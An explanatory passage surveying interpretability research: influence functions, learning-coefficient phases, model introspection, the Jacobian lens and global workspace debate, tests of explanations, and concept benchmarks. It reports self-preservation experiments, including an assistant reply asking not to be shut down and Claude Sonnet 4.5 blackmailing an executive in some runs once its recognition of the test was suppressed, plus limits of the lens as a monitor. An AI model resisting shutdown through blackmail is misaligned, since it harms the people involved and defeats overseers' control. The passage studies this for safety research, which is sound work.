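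The same gap can make a finding fail on new text. Suppose sentiment always changes with topic in a researcher's examples. Patching on those examples cannot separate the two, so a "sentiment" direction may stop working on texts where they do not change together. Joshi and colleagues recommend collecting examples in which the concepts vary separately, and stating which interventions and prompts a claim covers. Some methods provably recover concepts from such data under suitable assumptions, but researchers must still check that those assumptions hold for a real language model. Joshi and colleagues do not test whether studies that follow their advice generalise better.

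## What did it take from statistics, physics and psychology?

Activation patching can show which part of a trained network affects an answer, but not how training produced that part. To study training, researchers borrowed influence functions from statistics, which trace behaviour back to training examples. They also use a theory of phase transitions, which has close links to physics, to track how a network changes as it learns. From psychology, they took the more direct method of asking the subject, in this case the model. In 2026, Anthropic also tested whether a theory of human consciousness describes how Claude organises information.

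### Tracing behaviour to training data

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much each observation affects an estimate. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. Giving an observation $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the average by about $\varepsilon(z-4)$, so an extra weight of 0.01 on the 10 raises it to about 4.06.

Koh and Liang applied the same idea to neural networks in 2017. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on training example $z$, and let $f(\theta)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $z$ gains weight:

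$$\text{influence}(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Moving the weights in the direction of the last factor would increase the loss on $z$. Training moves them the opposite way, which is why there is a minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse moves the weights further in directions where the total loss is nearly flat. The first factor converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output.

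Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model. For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian has about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. It may also have no inverse, because some changes to the weights don't affect the loss.

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation called EK-FAC in 2023 to reach models of that size. It treats each layer separately and assumes the curvature within a layer factors into two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, this replaces a Hessian of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each.

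They found that the influential examples became more abstract as models grew. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts mostly shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion, they shared its themes, such as survival and AI systems with human-like emotions. But influence fell almost to zero when a training text mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order. For example, a text that names George Washington and then calls him the first president had little influence when the prompt gave the office and asked for the name.

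A model retrained without an example that has a high influence score may still behave the same way. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence estimates for neural networks often predict the results of such retraining poorly. These estimates better predict the effect of slightly adjusting the trained network while keeping its other outputs similar.

Later methods have mainly reduced the computation required. In 2024, Choe and colleagues introduced LoGra, which compresses and stores each example's gradient so that researchers can find the examples that influenced a new output without processing the training data again. In the same year, Chang and colleagues searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the examples that most influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. The most influential texts often didn't state the fact being traced, and an ordinary text search was better at finding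 passages that did. Barez and colleagues also cover OLMoTrace, which looks for word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data. A match shows a possible source, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

In 2025, Kreer and colleagues avoided inverting the Hessian altogether. They sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones and measured how the loss on a training example and the model's output varied together. The sampling comes from singular learning theory, which researchers also use to study phase transitions in training.

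### Training as a series of phases

Networks can change abruptly during training, much as steadily heated water suddenly boils. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised its training examples and only much later became accurate on new ones. But its trigonometric algorithm had been developing gradually before accuracy jumped. Researchers therefore need to measure a network's internal state as well as its performance.

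One candidate comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. He and colleagues described its use in interpretability as an emerging direction in 2024. The theory applies to degenerate solutions, where the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. To measure degeneracy, one asks how quickly the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the permitted increase in loss, $\epsilon$, gets smaller:

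$$V(\epsilon)\propto \epsilon^{\lambda}\quad\text{(ignoring logarithmic factors)}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has one weight and its loss is $w^2$. The loss stays below 0.01 when $w$ is within 0.1 of zero, and below 0.0001 when $w$ is within 0.01. Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the range by 10, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the same reduction in tolerance shrinks the range only from 0.32 to 0.1, so $\lambda = 1/4$. A network with $d$ weights and no degeneracy has $\lambda = d/2$, and a lower value means the solution is effectively simpler.

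Physicists predict which phase a material will be in by comparing free energies. The equivalent for a solution with average loss $L$ on $n$ training examples is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n$$

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy (169 against 395), but with 10,000 the complex one does (961 against 1,092). The preference switches at about 7,100 examples, although neither solution has changed. This calculation applies to Bayesian learning, which takes into account all possible settings of the weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path through those settings, so the theory suggests where to look for transitions in a real network but doesn't guarantee that they occur.

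Lau and colleagues made the coefficient measurable in 2023. Their method samples weights near the trained ones and records how much higher the loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\text{average } L(w)\;-\;L(w^*)\Big)$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained setting. The smaller the average rise, the more degenerate the solution.

Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They used the plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages and examined what the model learned in each. It first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases. It then developed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. The estimate uses no information about attention heads, so the match between the stages and what the model learned is good evidence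 that the estimate detects real changes inside the network.

Researchers have since applied these tools to larger models. In 2025, Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia, a family of open models, some with billions of parameters. They found that it tracked how far they could compress a model's weights before its loss rose. In 2026, Gordon and colleagues used the same kind of sampling on a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to group tokens by how the model's components respond when those tokens gain weight in the data. Wang and Murfet reported the same year that reweighting the training data could speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small model. For models with billions of parameters, researchers therefore have a summary measure of complexity, but no account like Hoogland and colleagues' of what a model learns and when. In *There Will Be a Scientific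 Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues aim more broadly for a "mechanics" of training modelled on physics.

### Asking models what they represent

Psychologists often ask people to explain themselves, but have learned not to accept the answers without checking them. In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1 in an addition suggests that language models need similar checks.

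Researchers can train a second model to describe a model's activations, rather than rely on the model's own account. In LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), the first model reads a prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. A copy of the model then receives the resulting activations and learns to answer questions such as how the first model will speak. Activation oracles (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) extend this method by training on a wider range of tasks. They could recover facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning, even though the facts were not in the prompt and the oracles had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations.

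A fluent answer may come from the second model's own knowledge. If the activations reveal that the text mentions Paris, the second model can add that Paris is in France, whether or not the first model represented France. Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model could do well on several popular tests of these methods without seeing the activations. A fair test should therefore compare the second model with one that sees only the text, and use questions that the text doesn't answer.

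In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models' reports about themselves by creating an internal state to check them against. He steered a model with a difference-of-means vector for a concept and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. It often reported noticing something before it had written any related word, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

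In another experiment, similar to the one with the photographs, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and explain why. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. This is evidence of some introspection, but it also means an experimenter can mislead the model by changing that state.

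### The global workspace and the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The paper introduces it by noting that people adjust their posture while reading without having to think about it, but can describe a plan to go shopping and reason about it. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes. The workspace has limited capacity, so pieces of information compete to enter it. In the version by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, entry is an abrupt, all-or-nothing event called ignition.

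Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. They started with information that the model could put into words, and found it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. This one records how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones:

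$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average covers positions $t'\ge t$ in a thousand texts, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Suppose a stream has two numbers, and the logit for "spider" equals the second. A middle layer holds the concept in the first, as (4, 0). The logit lens applies the unembedding directly, so "spider" scores 0. If later layers copy half of the first number into the second on average, $J_\ell$ turns (4, 0) into (4, 2), and "spider" scores 2, ignoring normalisation. Averaging over texts matters because a concept may lead the model to say a word only in one unusual context.

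Each token has its own direction at every layer, and Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. To replace one concept with another, they measure an activation along the two tokens' directions and swap the two values, without changing anything perpendicular to both directions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 outputs 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the output to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the unstated intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

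The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8", so the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in layers about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it.

They also tested whether the J-space has a special role. They derived concept vectors without using the J-lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance in the first task below and about 10–15% in the second.

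| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five answers when naming an item | New answer ranked first in a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the table, because it indicates that most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space.

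Other tasks bypass it, including the character counting that Claude uses to break lines. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, the count didn't appear in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers reduced performance on two-step reasoning to close to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Performance on arithmetic problems fell less when the model could write out its steps.

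The J-lens also partly explains introspective reports. The researchers asked the model about an injected thought without injecting one, and began its reply with a claim to have detected something. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the J-lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. The report of an injected thought was false, but the word matched something in the model's internal state. When the researchers injected a J-lens direction, the model named it in most trials.

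The most useful result for safety researchers comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. As the model read the scenario, the J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the team removed the directions for words of this kind. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, though it still declined in most runs after the removal.

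### Is it a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the functions of a global workspace, but not its full architecture. They found no clearly separate modules, and a transformer has no recurrent loops within a forward pass. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, agrees that the results don't settle the question. Gurnee and colleagues also warn against relying on the lens alone to monitor a model, because it can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

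Anthropic published invited replies from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The review wasn't fully independent, since discussions with Dehaene and Naccache led to new experiments in the paper. The first draft of their commentary had objected that nobody had shown ignition. Anthropic's team then blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. Activations in early layers followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the model they settled close to one country or the other.

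Dehaene and Naccache had also thought that about 25 active directions was high compared with the three or four items in human working memory. In later tests, the J-space held only about six unrelated words from a list at once, counting all its layers. Dehaene and Naccache still consider the lack of self-sustaining recurrent activity a key difference, although they accept that successive layers and generated tokens may partly make up for it.

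Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, writing in the same collection, accept that some of Claude's representations are unusually accessible for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system rather than becoming accessible through separate mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues report that feed-forward layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and that certain attention heads preferentially copy them. But the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later outputs, so one would expect them to have broad effects inside the model too. To show that the representations form one system, researchers would need to find shared mechanisms that control what enters it, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified any.

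Neel Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so they are probably not unique to Claude. In his commentary, he is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read, but he takes no firm view on the comparison with a global workspace. On some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence for separate steps is weaker there. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

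Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude's workspace may be verbal because the model can act only by producing tokens. If so, models that generate images could develop a visual component. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has since compared J-lens directions in language and vision models and reports that they approximately match after a rotation. That doesn't yet test the prediction, because two models can arrange concepts the same way without either using those directions to reason.

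## How can an explanation of a network be tested?

One way to test an interpretability method is to try it on a machine that people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did this by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I computer and early video games. The study used a simulation that another team had built by photographing the chip under a microscope and working out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

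In their version of a lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. The other 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to one more than the total.) The 186 belong to simple circuits such as adders, and presumably only one of the games needed that part while starting up. No transistor on the chip does anything specific to Donkey Kong, even if forcing it on stops only that game.

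Other methods gave equally tempting results:

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five published examples is directly related to the pixel's brightness |
| Average activity by region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
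| Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future | In Pitfall, the registers (small stores for numbers) did not appear to receive anything from the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Dimensionality reduction | Six patterns of joint activity, some of which followed the chip's clock or its signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

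An electrical engineer knows that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out by changing registers or memory. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. At every level, the engineer can state how a module's output depends on its input. None of the analyses came close to this understanding, even though Jonas and Kording had perfect data.

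### Is a network like a chip?

Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have been more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers have similar control over a network, because they can patch activations between two inputs that differ in one respect. The simulation would have allowed a similar experiment on the chip, such as copying one register's value from a run that adds 7 and 4 into a run that adds 2 and 3. The study is therefore better evidence against coarse lesions and correlations than against interventions in general.

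Even with finer experiments, networks are not easy to study. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that superposition may make representations more tangled in networks than in brains, and He and colleagues warn that functions may be harder to locate in networks.

A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, objects to the comparison itself. Engineers design a computer in separate layers, so whoever designs the transistors can ignore the games. Training doesn't separate a network this way, because it adjusts all the weights together to improve one final result. The parts of a network are therefore more likely than transistors to track things in the outside world, the post argues. This could explain why researchers find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model but no transistor for Donkey Kong. The argument is a reason to expect more meaningful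 correlations in networks, though each one could still mislead researchers as the pixel-brightness curves did.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, also considers networks a better test case than a chip, since their units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. She adds that when an analysis of a brain fails, researchers can blame an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state. With a network they have recorded everything, so they have to consider that the method may be at fault.

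### Comparing with a random network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests for the heat maps called saliency maps. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks had to memorise answers unrelated to the pictures. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from the popular method guided backpropagation hardly changed when the later layers became random. Such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. They can still look convincing, because people see the outline of a bird and find it a plausible reason for the network to answer "bird".

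Researchers have since applied the same idea to other tools, testing probes on random labels, sparse autoencoders on random networks, and non-linear maps between programs and activations on random language models. Barez and colleagues recommend it for circuits too. If removing a circuit of 20 heads lowers accuracy by 40 points, but removing 20 randomly chosen heads lowers it by 35, the experiment provides little evidence about that circuit.

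Failing such a check is a serious problem for a result, but passing it shows only that the result depends on what the network learned. If someone rewired the chip at random, the transistors' tuning to pixel brightness would probably disappear too, but that tuning would still be the wrong explanation of how the chip works.

### Networks with a known answer

Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to try their methods on processors first, because there they can check the answer. Interpretability researchers can build networks whose workings they already know. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. For example, a program might compute what share of the tokens so far are "x". One part of the compiled network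 marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. An attention head then attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages their marks. For the text "x a x b", the result at the last token is 0.5. A circuit-finding method run on this network should return these parts and no others.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions, so there is no superposition unless researchers compress the network afterwards. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of more realistic models, each trained by gradient descent to match a known program. The training makes swapping a chosen part's activations between two inputs change the output in the same way as swapping the matching variable in the program. It also penalizes any effect of the other parts on the output. Some of the models follow programs from Tracr, and one follows the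 circuit for naming the indirect object.

If a method fails on such an easy case, researchers have little reason to trust it on a large language model. Success is harder to interpret. Lindsay warns that researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it and then credit the method. A colleague could prevent this by keeping the program secret until the analysis is finished. But Lindsay also objects that people build test systems with the kinds of mechanism they already expect, and secrecy would not solve that problem. She considers it much stronger evidence when a method reveals a mechanism nobody had thought of.

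### Predicting something new

Even when nobody knows the answer in advance, researchers can derive a prediction from their explanation and run an experiment that might refute it. Lindsay calls this experimentally validated understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and include falsifiable explanations in their definition of the field.

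A prediction is most useful when rival explanations lead to different predictions. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition both give correct sums, but they can be told apart because they produce different signals for opposite numbers. The prediction that a bracket-counting circuit would fail on long lists was informative for the same reason, since an algorithm that really counted brackets would not fail there.

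Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, derives many testable predictions from one explanation. The researcher states which inputs should be equivalent for a component, swaps the component's activations between those inputs and checks whether the network's behavior changes. For example, if a network decides whether a number is even, an explanation might claim that one component carries only the last digit. Its activations for 3,418 and 908 should then be interchangeable. If swapping them changes the answer, the component also carries other information that the network uses.

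But suppose the component carries only whether the number is even. The explanation is then wrong but still passes, because two numbers with the same last digit are either both even or both odd. Causal scrubbing can catch an explanation that leaves out something the network uses, but not one that adds unnecessary detail. If a researcher claims that every detail of the input matters, the explanation can never fail the test, because there are no swaps to make.

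### Proving accuracy

Experiments leave some inputs untested. In 2024, Gross and colleagues used explanations to prove that small transformers answer correctly on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. The networks read a few numbers and had to output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would be a valid proof, but it would be long and require no understanding of the network.

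The explanation allows a shorter proof. Each network has one attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified version that ignores position, suppose the largest number's attention score is at least 3.3 higher than each of the other three. Its share of the attention is then at least

$$\frac{e^{3.3}}{e^{3.3}+3}\approx 90\%$$

Suppose also that attending only to the largest number would put its logit at least 5 above any rival's, and that attending only to another number would put it at most 20 below. The right answer's lead is then at least

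$$0.9\times 5-0.1\times 20=2.5$$

The network must therefore be right on every input that meets these conditions. Checking the conditions requires tables of how pairs of numbers interact, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, rather than 16.8 million runs of the network.

A short proof may guarantee less than the network achieves. If the gap in attention scores is 2, the proof guarantees the largest number only 71% of the attention, and the guaranteed lead becomes about −2.2. The network may still answer correctly, because the worst attention and the worst copying rarely occur together, but this proof doesn't establish that. A researcher can therefore judge an explanation by how much accuracy it guarantees in a proof of a given length. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding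 of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

They also identified an obstacle to scaling the method. Real networks deviate slightly from any tidy explanation, in ways that have no pattern. If each of 100 components might lower the right answer's lead by up to 0.05, the proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 5, even though random errors of that size would mostly cancel out and typically add up to 0.5 or less.

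### When many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to list every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tried both common strategies, one of which is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. For this strategy, they ran every sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

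A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if every activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only those above 1.5 do. Both descriptions match the activations, which don't determine where the threshold should be.

The other strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and searches for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms by swapping activations between inputs, and found 159 places or combinations of places where the swaps gave perfect results, including some for each algorithm.

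The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only part examined. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

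XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise the researchers added), and many explanations can fit four cases. Language models handle far more varied inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but they are also far larger, which should allow more. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

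The totals also count the same algorithm at different locations as incompatible explanations. This seems too strict in some cases. A network may compute something twice, as backup heads in GPT-2 suggest, and then both locations can be right.

If explanations are not unique, a perfect score on these criteria doesn't show that a researcher has found *the* mechanism. Some explanations are still better than others, since most possible circuits fail the tests. There is also still a fact about how the network works, because the weights determine every activation exactly. The dispute is over which shorter description to accept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, which could be true even if several explanations fit equally well.

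How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions from different starting points. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a model may accept any explanation that works for that task. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know more, because two explanations can fit every tested input equally well and still imply changes to different neurons.

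Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit. These criteria would rule out some of the 85 circuits, because a circuit that works alone may contribute little when the rest of the network is running.

### From "present" to "mechanism"

Tests can support claims of different strength. Hu and colleagues set out principles for moving from one kind of claim to a stronger one. One can arrange them as a ladder, although Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go back and forth between the steps. The induction circuit, which continues "A B … A" with "B", shows what each step requires:

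| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence for the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Someone can read it from the activations | The position of "B" carries the information that the previous token was "A" |
| The network uses it | Changing it changes later activations or the output | Removing induction heads from small attention-only models makes them worse at using earlier text to predict later text |
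| A part has a particular role | Predictions that rival accounts of the role don't share | The heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which a stored list of common pairs can't explain |
| The parts work together in a particular way | Interventions on the connections between them | The later head finds "B" only because an earlier head has marked it |
| The mechanism is general | The same organisation in other networks, tasks or training runs | Similar heads appear in many models, but larger models involve more parts |

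In small attention-only models, the evidence reaches the fourth step, so calling the circuit a mechanism seems justified. The case is less clear for larger models. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads in models of many sizes in 2022, and they had strong causal evidence for the small models but mostly correlations for the large ones. For the transistors whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong, the evidence reaches just the second step, because the lesions showed that the game needed them but not what they did.

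Two of the principles apply at every step. Researchers should check how much a result depends on measurement choices, such as the corrupted text used in patching. They should also treat the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis. If different models use the same algorithm but implement it with different heads, the algorithm is probably the better unit, and the researcher has to return to the earlier steps using that unit.

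Hu and colleagues also warn that a mechanism found in a model trained on scientific data is only a hypothesis about nature, because the model may predict the data by a different process from the one that produced them. Testing that hypothesis requires evidence from outside the model.

### Five ways to score an explanation

Hu and colleagues describe what researchers may conclude from their evidence, but not how to measure its strength. Barez and colleagues propose scores on five dimensions:

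| Dimension | Example of a score | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between the estimated importance of components and the measured effect of changing them | What the important components do |
| Completeness | Share of lost performance that a reconstruction of the activations restores | Whether the reconstruction consists of meaningful parts |
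| Stability | Overlap between results from different random seeds | Whether the shared result is correct |
| Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity | Which role the components play |
| Human interpretability | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it | Whether the explanation matches the model's internal steps |

Some of these scores depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 normally, 2.4 with reconstructed activations and 6 with the activations removed. The reconstruction restores (6 − 2.4)/(6 − 2), or 90%, of the lost performance. If a harsher way of removing the activations raises the loss to 10, the same reconstruction scores 95%.

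Necessity and sufficiency can also point in opposite directions. With $M$ as the model's performance,

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M(\text{circuit removed})}{M(\text{intact})},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M(\text{circuit alone})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

If either of two heads can do a task without the other, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. These scores are reversed if the task needs both heads. A low score on one measure therefore doesn't show that a head is irrelevant.

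Specificity is the effect on the behaviour of interest divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. A transistor whose failure stops only Donkey Kong has an effect of 1 on that game and 0 on the other two games tested, so its specificity is 1/(1 + 0 + 0) = 1. Its necessity is also 1. Calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would still be a mistake. Testing more games, or simpler programs that use the same adder, would probably have lowered its specificity, so a high score means little unless the controls are well chosen.

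Barez and colleagues want researchers to define the behaviour and the baselines before they start, run their method with several seeds, and report results on all five dimensions, along with any failures. They accept that other metrics may suit some studies better, that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation could take too many resources for large models. Studies with human participants are especially slow, and experts in interpretability may understand explanations that other people can't.

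None of the five dimensions directly compares an explanation with alternative explanations. Stability comes closest, but it compares repeated runs of one method, which could all produce the same wrong explanation. All 85 circuits in the XOR network would score perfectly on sufficiency. A researcher whose explanation scores well should therefore also look for a different explanation that scores as well, and then for an input or an intervention for which the two make different predictions.

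## Which tools do best on the same task?

Random baselines, compiled networks and fresh predictions can test a single result, but a researcher choosing between two tools has to run both on the same task. For years, people who proposed a new method usually chose their own models, data and scoring methods. Several groups have published shared benchmarks since 2025. Methods that learn from labelled examples do best on many of these benchmarks, but for steering a model or uncovering its hidden behaviour, the best methods don't use the model's internals at all.

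### Detecting and steering known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. Each concept came from the published label of an SAE latent, so the SAEs always had a latent that supposedly matched. Most of the other methods learned from 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

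The detection test measured how well each method could identify new texts that contained the concept. Some texts were designed to mislead by using a related word in a different sense. The steering test measured how well each method could bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a single low rating reduces it sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

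| Method | Detection (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
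| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference of means, Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 and the linear probe were statistically tied for detection, but the probe was one of the worst methods for steering. This fits Park and colleagues' argument that measuring a concept and changing it generally require different vectors.

The word counter doesn't use the network at all, yet it scored only 0.028 below the best method. Much of the detection task can therefore be solved from vocabulary alone, so a high score is weak evidence about what the network represents. The word counter may have done well partly because a language model wrote the texts containing each concept, and such texts have statistical patterns that show up in word counts.

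The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers picked the latent. Picking it with the labelled texts instead of by its published label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the labels must have described their latents badly. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing a latent that detects the concept better didn't improve steering.

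Prompting had an advantage because developers train chat models to follow prompts. Its steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. Prompting is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to control a model's answers. This result matters less to someone who wants to know whether a particular direction affects the model's behaviour, since a prompt can't test that.

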